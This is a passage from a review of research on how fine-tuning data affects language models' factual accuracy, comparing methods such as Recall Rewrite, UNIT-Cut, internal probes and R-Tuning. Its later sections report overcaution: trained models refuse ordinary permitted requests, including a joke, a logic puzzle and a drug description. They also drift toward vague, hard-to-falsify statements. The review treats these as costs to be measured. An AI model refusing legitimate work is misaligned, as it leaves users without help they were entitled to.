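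Automatic steps introduced other errors. The checker's labels matched human labels on 83% of about 3,000 claims, and joining the claims into paragraphs occasionally added false information. When Newman and colleagues ran Mistral's biographies through the procedure, the checker marked 94.4% of the claims in the finished text as supported. In principle, it should have been 100%. These errors are too small to explain most of the gaps.

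### How the internal probe works

The internal filter is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Newman and colleagues gave the model the original prompt followed by a single claim and recorded its activations at the last token, in one of the middle layers. If *h* is this list of numbers, the probe estimates:

$$P(\text{supported}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}$$

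The researchers trained only the weights *w*. If *w*·*h* is positive, the probability is above one half and the claim stays in the training text. To train the probe, they used claims that they had labelled as supported or unsupported by comparing them with Wikipedia. These claims were about subjects that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. For the biographies, the subjects were 250 people.

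The probe uses the model's reaction to a claim, so it doesn't directly test whether the claim is known. The researchers describe it as a measure of what the model believes, but a more cautious description is that it finds a pattern in the activations that often accompanies supported claims. That pattern could reflect how familiar the claim is, but also how vague it is.

In every test, models answered more accurately after training on their own text that had passed the probe than on their own text that had passed the evidence filter, by 0.1 to 7.9 points. This is surprising because the probe let through more unsupported claims, so a developer who chose the dataset with more accurate claims would have got the less accurate model. Of the claims the probe kept, 85.6% were supported in Mistral's biographies but only 63.5% in Gemma's plot summaries.

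Removing the claims the probe rejected from the reference text also helped, raising Mistral's result on biographies from 54.9% to 66.9%. The researchers treat everything in the reference text as correct, so removing false claims can't explain this gain. The gain was also larger for obscure people, judging by mentions in a large open collection of training text. It was 26 points for the least-mentioned quarter and 9 points for the most-mentioned quarter, which fits the explanation that unfamiliar facts cause the harm. But for Llama 2's biographies, the probe rejected every claim in the reference text, so it can't always separate useful from harmful material.

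Vagueness probably accounts for part of the benefit. The claims that only the probe accepted were shorter and less specific than those that only the evidence filter accepted. For example, only the probe accepted the claim that George Washington was taught the classics, while only the evidence filter accepted the claim that he was born at Popes Creek Landing. A model trained on the probe's choices can learn to make statements that are hard to get wrong. One of Mistral's biographies read, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work."

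Two annotators rated the detail in 100 of Mistral's biographies from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.95. Of these biographies, 37% earned the top score and 17 were refusals. Mistral made far fewer false statements after the additional training, but its supported claims per biography also fell, from roughly 19 to about eight when it answered.

Training on one subject also affected answers about others. After training on its own plot summaries with the internal filter, Mistral wrote biographies in which 68.6% of claims were supported, but it declined 44.5% of the requests. It can't have learned much about those people from plot summaries, so the improvement must come mainly from changes in how it answers.

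Newman and colleagues also tested short answers, using trivia questions. Training on correct reference answers reduced Mistral's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%, while training on its own answers that passed the evidence filter raised it to 72.9%. The probe gave 71.0%, though results varied by about five points or more between runs. The probe may have lost its advantage because a model can't avoid errors by being vague when the answer is a single name.

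### Training on false answers

These experiments also test the effect of false claims. The model's own text was the same length with and without the evidence filter, but the unfiltered text contained many more unsupported claims. Removing those claims improved the results in all nine tests, by 7 to 20 points. However, some of the claims were probably guesses about things the model didn't know, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of false claims from the effect of unknown ones.

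In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from Dolly and on a version in which they had made half of the answers wrong. They did the same with Super-Natural Instructions and a cleaned version of Alpaca. To create the errors, they used a program to change "True" to "False" and replace numbers with random ones, and used GPT-4 to rewrite longer answers to make them incorrect. They tested the models on 1,000 prompts from FLAN 2021, a human-made instruction collection.

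The paper reports that the corrupted version of Super-Natural Instructions led to worse performance. It also plots the Dolly comparison but draws no separate conclusion about it. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about crowd-written answers than one would expect from its design.

Its two measures are also poorly suited to detecting factual errors. ROUGE counts the words or phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, and the other measure scores similarity of meaning. If the reference is "The Commodore 64 was released in August 1982", an answer with January instead of August shares seven of its eight words and still gets a high score. A correct answer in different words can score much lower. Corrupted training data could therefore make a model's dates and names less accurate without changing these scores much.

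A corruption rate of 50% is also extreme, and many of the errors were crude. A random number is easier to recognise as wrong than a volunteer's plausible mistake, and the model may learn something different from it. Nobody appears to have introduced realistic errors into crowd-written answers at rates such as 1%, 5% and 10% and then measured factual accuracy.

Correcting existing errors would be closer to what developers do. FaithDial, a 2022 dataset, contains corrected versions of dialogues from Wizard of Wikipedia, where Dziri and colleagues had found many unsupported replies. Training one model on the original replies and another on the corrected ones keeps the conversations the same, so any difference between the models would have to come from the corrections.

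But the corrections only make each reply consistent with a supplied passage. Training on corrected dialogues can show whether a model learns to stay close to a source, but it is little evidence of whether the model recalls facts correctly without one. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) accordingly uses FaithDial to test faithfulness to a source and measures factual knowledge with other tests.

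### Comparing whole datasets

Many comparisons change the prompts along with the answers. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from 2023, on 40,000 examples from each of three sources: FLAN, a set of academic tasks turned into instructions; ShareGPT, a set of conversations with ChatGPT; and Self-Instruct, which a model wrote. GPT-4 extracted the claims from each model's answers to about 1,000 questions and judged them. In a separate test on ChatGPT's answers, GPT-4's verdicts matched human annotators' at least 91% of the time.

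| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | Open domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 32.3% | 28.8% | 18.3% | 32.7% | 31.5% |
| ShareGPT | 25.3% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Self-Instruct | 31.3% | 30.8% | 14.7% | 30.9% | 30.6% |

The figures are the average share of false claims in an answer. Training on ShareGPT gave the lowest share in all five subjects, even though its answers came from a much stronger model and may have contained many facts LLaMA 7B had not learned. The datasets also differ in their questions and in the length and format of their answers, so this result doesn't refute Schulman's warning about copying stronger models. None of the three is a set of answers written by a crowd for an assistant, so the table doesn't show whether human or machine answers work better.

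Li and colleagues also tested a filter that depends on the model being trained. They started with 100,000 model-written examples, measured how predictable each instruction was to LLaMA 7B, and removed the most and least predictable ones. In the open-domain test, the share of answers with at least one false claim fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, and the average share of false claims fell from 30.0% to 24.1%. In education, the share of answers with a false claim fell from 64.1% to 49.6%, but the average share of false claims fell only from 29.6% to 27.9%. This suggests that the answers had become shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be false.

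Das and colleagues compared training on human-made and model-written datasets of equal size, with mixed results. On FLAN 2021, training on the human-made Dolly dataset produced answers most similar to the reference answers, scoring 0.339 against 0.304 for the model-written cleaned Alpaca. On Instructions in the Wild, a set of user prompts, cleaned Alpaca scored 0.638 and Dolly 0.424. The researchers write that both human-made datasets beat both model-written ones on FLAN 2021, but their own scores put Super-Natural Instructions, which is human-made, below cleaned Alpaca. They also report more hallucinations after training on model-written data, based on a manual check of 50 test prompts, but don't give the counts.

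### Released base and tuned models

Comparing a published base model with its tuned versions takes less compute than training new models. Hong and colleagues averaged each model's scores on several tests of factual knowledge, including trivia questions and true-or-false judgements, for models from 2021 to 2023.

| Base model | Tuned version | Base score | Tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 40.1 | 42.5 |
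| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | 40.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B Chat | 44.5 | 44.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 55.4 | 50.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| Falcon 7B | Falcon 7B Instruct | 41.7 | 38.9 |

Four tuned versions improved and three got worse, so turning a base model into an assistant does not always make it less factual. The tuning method or data must matter, because Vicuna scored nine points higher than Llama 2 7B Chat although both began as the same base model.

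The table can't show which part of the training made the difference, because the models' developers used different prompts, answers, amounts of data and training settings, and some added preference training. A tuned model may also score higher without knowing more, because it understands the test's format better. The score also combines answering questions with judging statements, so it may not show that a model has become better at spotting false claims but worse at avoiding them in its own answers.

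Answer length again complicates the comparison when answers are long. Lin and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B Chat, Meta's own assistant, and found a FActScore of 33.2 for biographies, 20 points below the base model. They take this as a sign that standard training encourages false claims even when a company uses its own private data. But the assistant made 67 claims per biography, more than twice as many as the base model, and 23.4 of them were correct, compared with 15.3 for the base model. Meta had also trained it on human preferences, so its low score can't be attributed to the human answers it learned to reproduce.

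## Rewriting crowd-written answers to fit what the model knows

Replacing a volunteer's whole answer also discards the true facts that the model already knew. Editing the answer claim by claim can keep them. Becker and colleagues edited the answers in 3,468 opening exchanges from OASST1 in several ways, then trained Qwen 3 4B separately on each edited version and on the originals. Their most accurate model made far fewer false claims than the one trained on the original answers, but it refused to write half of the biographies they requested.

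### How Recall Rewrite tests a claim

Recall Rewrite, the paper's main method, removes claims that the base model can't recall. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini does the editing. It splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about every claim that depends on knowledge. Each question must make sense without the original answer and must not reveal the fact. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini marks each reply as confirming the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

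Let *e*_j be the number of confirming answers to question *j*, and *d*_j the number of contradicting ones. The claim stays in the answer if both conditions hold:

$$\left|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\right| \ge 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\right| \le 2$$

At least two of the five questions must therefore get a confirming answer, and at most two may get a contradicting one. The table applies this rule to the claim that the Commodore 64 came out in August 1982, using invented questions and answers.

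| Question | First answer | Second answer | Any confirming? | Any contradicting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the Commodore 64 go on sale? | August 1982 | January 1982 | Yes | Yes |
| In what month and year did the Commodore 64 reach shops? | August 1982 | August 1982 | Yes | No |
| What was the Commodore 64's release date? | 1982 | 1982 | No | No |
| When could customers first buy a Commodore 64? | January 1982 | August 1982 | Yes | Yes |
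| In what month and year did Commodore launch the Commodore 64? | August 1982 | 1982 | Yes | No |

Four questions have a confirming answer and two have a contradicting one, so the claim stays. If the last answer had been "January 1982", three questions would have had a contradicting answer and the claim would have been removed, even though half the answers would still have named August.

The rule can also be lenient. A claim can pass with only two confirming answers and four contradicting ones, as long as the contradicting answers come from two questions. Becker and colleagues allow some contradictions because a vague question can have several correct answers. They require two confirming questions because a question that closely follows the claim's wording can lead the model to the right answer. Even so, the model may get a passing claim wrong more often than right.

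GPT-5 mini then removes the failed claims and changes as little else as possible. For example, when asked how much wood a woodchuck would chuck, one volunteer wrote that groundhogs eat up to one pound of vegetation a day. All ten of Qwen's answers contradicted that figure, so the rewritten answer is that a woodchuck would chuck "a modest amount of wood". Most edits were small, and half of the rewritten answers kept at least 97% of their original length. GPT-5 mini replaced 302 answers with refusals because too little information remained.

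The editing cost about $44 in fees for GPT-5 mini, not counting the computing needed to run Qwen. At the same rate, a million answers would cost about $12,700. Becker and colleagues see the method more as a way to diagnose the problem than as a finished procedure for large datasets.

### What the removed claims contain

The 8,199 claims that Qwen couldn't recall, about a fifth of those that depend on knowledge, may include volunteers' mistakes as well as true facts the model doesn't know. If a volunteer gave the wrong year and Qwen consistently gave the right one, Qwen's answers would contradict the claim, and the method would remove it as unknown to the model. Without an audit of the human answers, the number of mistakes among the removed claims is unknown. The 79.4% pass rate doesn't measure the volunteers' accuracy either, because a mistaken claim passes if Qwen makes the same mistake.

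Some removals probably reflect faults in the test. It removed 392 claims that at least six of the ten answers confirmed, because too many questions also drew a contradiction. Another 1,575 removed claims had no contradicting answers. One of these stated that a large language model is trained to process and generate human language. Most of Qwen's answers said "language model" without "large", and GPT-5 mini did not accept them as confirmation. The two groups make up 24% of the removed claims, although the second probably includes some facts that Qwen lacked, since a model can answer an unfamiliar question vaguely.

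The researchers have published the claims, questions and answers, so someone else could fact-check a random sample of the removed claims. That would give a first estimate of how many were volunteers' mistakes.

### Other ways to choose the claims

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, remove claims from human answers without asking any questions. Their method, UNIT-Cut, uses the probabilities that the base model gives to the words of a claim. At each token, it lists the model's most likely alternatives. A second model sorts these into alternatives that keep the claim's meaning, alternatives that contradict it, and alternatives that do neither. Leaving out the last group gives a score for the token, and the token scores give the claim's uncertainty:

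$$\mathrm{CCP}(x)=\frac{P_{\text{same}}(x)}{P_{\text{same}}(x)+P_{\text{contradict}}(x)}, \qquad U = 1-\prod_{x}\mathrm{CCP}(x)$$

*P*_same and *P*_contradict are the total probabilities of the first two groups. Suppose that after "The Commodore 64 came out in", a model gives "August" a probability of 0.3, "January" 0.45 and "the" 0.2. "The" doesn't specify a month, so it isn't counted, and the score for "August" is 0.3/0.75, or 0.4. If every other token in the claim scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.6.

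Wu and colleagues remove the most uncertain quarter of the claims in a dataset, so a model that knew nearly everything in the data would lose about the same share of claims as one that knew very little. Becker and colleagues add that the uncertainty score depends on how a claim is worded and where it appears in the answer. A volunteer's earlier sentences can also make a later fact easier to predict, whereas Recall Rewrite queries the model about each fact without them.

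In Evidence Rewrite, another method from Becker and colleagues, the base model drafts an answer to a factual prompt and then expands it to about twice the length. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, checks each claim against Wikipedia and writes a new answer from the claims that pass. The method discards the volunteer's factual answer, so it avoids human mistakes rather than correcting them. The researchers also repeated the approach of Lin and colleagues, which trains on the base model's own factual answers without checking them.

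### Fewer false claims and fewer biographies

The table shows results for 500 biographies. The counts of false claims are approximate, calculated from the number and share of supported claims.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | False claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| Model's own answers, unchecked | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
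| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| UNIT-Cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite more than doubled FActScore, from 34.1 to 76.4, but this score counts refusals as fully supported, and the model refused 252 of the 500 requests. Without refusals, the average score is about 52. In the biographies the model did write, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell by half.

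About 8 points of this 20-point rise come from more accurate biographies, and about 12 from declining to write about people the model knew little about. For the people whom both models described, 48.5% of claims were supported after training on the original answers and 56.3% after Recall Rewrite. In those biographies, the average number of false claims fell from 15.6 to 8.0, and the average number of true ones fell from 14.7 to 10.3.

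Most of the refusals were sensible. The model trained on the original answers wrote biographies of 248 of the people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe. In 224 of those biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in the Eurovision Song Contest.

UNIT-Cut is the better choice for developers who want an assistant that nearly always answers. Compared with training on the original answers, it avoided about 2,900 false claims and lost only 18 supported ones, while Recall Rewrite avoided about 7,000 false claims but lost 2,500 supported ones. The WildHalu test covers 500 subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. On this test, 76.6% of claims were supported after training on the original answers, 81.2% with UNIT-Cut and 84.2% with Recall Rewrite. The model trained with UNIT-Cut never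 refused to answer and made slightly more supported claims than the model trained on the original answers. The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused 55 times.

Training on the model's own unchecked answers didn't help on either test, although Lin and colleagues had found modest gains with Llama 2 70B. One likely reason is that Qwen 3 4B is much smaller and may have made up more of the text it was then trained on. Evidence Rewrite removed unsupported claims from similar text and did better, which fits this explanation. Some of its advantage came from the expansion step, which made the drafts longer. Without that step, only 37.8% of claims in the biographies were supported.

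### How much depends on the refusals in the data

Recall Rewrite removes unknown claims from the training data and adds 302 refusals. In a separate run, Becker and colleagues used the same filter but only 100 refusals. The model then declined 66 biographies instead of 252. FActScore fell from 76.4 to 49.7, and the share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-Cut's 45.1%. This version also produced only 2,989 supported claims, far fewer than UNIT-Cut did.

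This seriously qualifies the main result. The refusals seem to account for a large part of the gain, at least on biographies, because cutting their number made the model answer more often but much less accurately. If removing unknown claims were enough by itself, accuracy should not have fallen so much. Another experiment showed, however, that refusals alone are not enough.

### Varying the share of known claims

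To test the effect of unknown claims more directly, Becker and colleagues made three training sets that differed only in which knowledge-dependent claims the answers contained. All three had the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same number of other answers. The results are again for biographies.

| Known claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported | FActScore |
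|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

The model trained only on known claims was clearly the most accurate. Its training answers were also the longest, so its advantage can't come from training on short answers, which improved accuracy in Newman and colleagues' work.

Harm did not grow steadily with the share of unknown claims. The 50% model was almost level with the 0% model, whereas steady growth would have put it about halfway between the 0% and 100% models. The 50% and 0% models were also close on WildHalu, where 78.7% and 79.0% of their claims were supported, compared with 84.7% for the 100% model.

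The way the researchers built the sets may explain this. From each answer, they kept the largest group of claims that matched each set's mix of known and unknown claims. An answer with nine known and three unknown claims would contribute the nine known claims to the first set, three of each kind to the second, and the three unknown claims to the third. Since most answers have more known than unknown claims, the second and third sets contain nearly the same number of unknown claims. The results may therefore depend on how many unknown claims the model is trained on, and adding known claims may do little to offset the harm.

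Refusals also fell abruptly with the same 302 examples, from 214 when all the other claims were known to 13 when half were unknown. This is good evidence for Schulman's argument that answers containing unknown facts teach a model to respond regardless of what it knows. It also makes the drop in accuracy look sharper, because the first model skipped many of the hardest people and the other two attempted nearly all of them.

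The test has no training set with between 50% and 100% known claims, the range where OASST1 lies. Accuracy might fall as soon as a few unknown claims appear, or it might stay steady until there are many more. Training sets with 95%, 90% and 80% known claims would be more useful to a developer deciding whether to filter real data. The experiment also covers only one base model and one dataset.

### False refusals

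UnknownBench mixes ordinary questions with ones that have no answer because they rest on a false premise or mention something that doesn't exist. Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of each, so readers can calculate how often each model declined an ordinary question from its precision and recall.

| Source of the unanswerable questions | Unanswerable, declined: original answers | Unanswerable, declined: Recall Rewrite | Answerable, declined: original answers | Answerable, declined: Recall Rewrite |
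|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Nouns replaced with invented ones | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

With Recall Rewrite, the model declined more of the unanswerable questions but made roughly twice as many false refusals. The share of questions it handled correctly fell by 1.8 points on the first set and rose by 3.8 and 2.6 points on the other two. The model was much more willing to decline, but only slightly better at deciding when to do so.

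Some false refusals came from the editing. Of the 302 refusals in the training data, 114 replaced answers that had lost at most a quarter of their knowledge-dependent claims, and seven replaced answers that had lost none. One of the seven was a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today could have eaten pizza. Programming answers were also more common among the refusals (31%) than among the remaining answers (14%). GPT-5 mini discarded one working program because of a single doubtful claim about how to number a sequence.

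The trained model also refused some tasks that need no facts. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, it refused 30, including a request for a joke about a man who works for the US tax service. The model trained on the original answers met the requirements on 20 of those 30 prompts, and the Recall Rewrite model met them on four. On prompts without refusals, the two models performed about equally. Becker and colleagues suggest barring the editor from refusing when no claim has been removed.

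False refusals can also hide useful knowledge. On WildHalu, the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe Lovenox, a drug for blood clots, although the model trained on the original answers had made 21 claims about it, all supported. Developers therefore need to count false refusals alongside false claims. In its safety section, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) likewise recommends counting false refusals alongside harmful answers, because a model that always refuses is safe but useless.

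### Results with other models and data

Becker and colleagues repeated the main comparison with OLMo 3 7B. The Allen Institute has released versions of this model from each stage of its training, so the researchers could compare Recall Rewrite with preference training and reinforcement learning.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Refusals | Supported claims in biographies | Share supported in biographies | Share supported on WildHalu |
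|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Allen Institute, after DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Allen Institute, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| OASST1, original answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| OASST1, Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

Recall Rewrite again beat the original answers in accuracy, and it had the highest share of supported claims on WildHalu. On biographies, the institute's final model was more accurate than the Recall Rewrite model and gave about 1,100 more supported claims, despite refusing nearly twice as often. Later training can therefore make a model more cautious without such a large loss of detail. The institute used different data as well as extra stages, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better. It also doesn't show whether combining them would add to the benefits,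 because nobody applied the institute's later stages to the Recall Rewrite model.

The tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on the base model. They used LIMA and LFRQA, a collection of long human-written answers in seven fields, including medicine and finance. Truthfulness, the share of claims that evidence supports, rose in all 32 comparisons after UNIT-Cut. For informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model trained on LIMA and ignored whether either was true. The score is the share of comparisons the answer won, with ties counting as half. These are the results on biographies after training on all of LFRQA:

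| Base model | Truthfulness, original answers | Truthfulness, UNIT-Cut | Informativeness, original answers | Informativeness, UNIT-Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2% | 70.5% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.6% | 54.4% | 47.5% | 39.7% |

UNIT-Cut removed about the same share of claims for both models, but it helped Llama four times as much as Qwen. Training on all of LFRQA instead of a tenth of it lowered Llama's truthfulness on biographies from 56.5% to 50.2% but raised Qwen's from 41.1% to 49.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same data contains more unfamiliar facts for weaker models and that these facts do them more harm, as expected from the argument about guessing. The evidence is suggestive, but the two models come from different companies and differ in more than how much they know.

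Using more instruction data doesn't solve the problem. When Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on Tülu 3, a much larger open mixture, 34.4% of the claims in its biographies were supported, slightly less than with the original OASST1 answers.

### Teaching a model to express doubt

Developers can also keep unfamiliar claims in the data and teach the model to flag them. UNIT-Ref, a second method from Wu and colleagues, leaves the human answer intact and adds a list of its most uncertain claims. After an answer about Paris, the model might add that it is unsure of the population. Readers keep the detail and know what to check. But the model still trains on every unfamiliar claim, so this method doesn't stop new facts from interfering with old ones.

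In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the base model every question in a training set and compared each reply with the answer in the data. They added "I am sure" to the training answer if the two matched and "I am unsure" if they didn't. After training, the model answers a question and then states whether it is sure.

On each of three sets of unanswerable questions, LLaMA-7B refused at least 95% after R-Tuning and at most 35% after ordinary training. However, a model that refused every question would have scored 100% on these sets. A harder test is whether the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. On factual questions from subjects outside the training data, R-Tuning raised the score on this test from 64.1 to 77.3 for LLaMA-13B but lowered it from 78.1 to 74.6 for LLaMA-7B.

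Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the answer to an uncertain question with an expression of doubt. Unlike the original, this version doesn't train the model on facts it doesn't know. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the name R-Tuning for a procedure of this kind, with "I don't know" as the target answer. Both versions can make a model too hesitant. In the experiments in *Know the Unknown* (2024), training models to reject unknown questions made them less able to answer known ones with confidence, and countering this required a second stage of training.

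Meta used a related technique, knowledge probing, when it trained Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the aim was for the model to "know what it knows" rather than to learn new facts. The developers took passages from the pre-training data, had Llama 3 write questions about them, and sampled its answers. Llama 3 then graded those answers against the passages. Where it was consistently wrong, the developers added a refusal to the training data. The refusals therefore cover questions the model can't answer reliably, as in the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues. Knowledge probing adds new examples without changing existing human answers, so any facts in those answers that the model doesn't know would remain in the training data.

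### Correcting answers against sources

None of these methods checks whether a volunteer's answer is true. Correcting the answers against sources would do that, but it addresses a different problem. The table shows how each method would treat three of the earlier example claims about the Commodore 64.

| Method | True but unknown: it has a MOS 6510 processor | False but known: it came out in January 1982 | False and unknown: it has a 64-bit processor |
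|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the answer against sources | Keeps it | Corrects it | Corrects it |
| Recall Rewrite | Removes it | Keeps it | Removes it |
| UNIT-Cut | Removes it if it is in the most uncertain quarter | Probably keeps it | Removes it if it is in the most uncertain quarter |
| Evidence Rewrite | Leaves it out unless the model happens to write it | Removes it from the model's draft | Removes it from the model's draft |
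| R-Tuning, original version | Keeps it and adds "I am unsure" | Keeps it and adds "I am sure" | Keeps it and adds "I am unsure" |

Methods based on the model's knowledge have the most trouble with the January claim. R-Tuning would train the model to express certainty about its mistake. Changing the training procedure, as Kaplan and colleagues did with self-distillation, would also leave the false month in the data.

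Correcting a factual error can train the model to state something it wouldn't have produced itself. For example, an editor might change January to August because August is correct, even though the model wouldn't have given that month. Deleting the date would avoid training on either month, but it would make the answer less informative.

The two kinds of editing can work together if correction comes first. If a base model knows that Louis Bonaparte became king of Holland in 1806, Recall Rewrite would remove William I from Dolly's false answer and probably leave a refusal, teaching the model to withhold something it knows. The original version of R-Tuning would train it to answer "William I" and add that it is unsure. If an editor first changed the answer to Louis Bonaparte, it would pass the recall test, and the model would be trained on a true answer that it already knows. Nobody appears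 to have corrected OASST1 or Dolly, tested the corrected claims on a base model, and then trained on the result.
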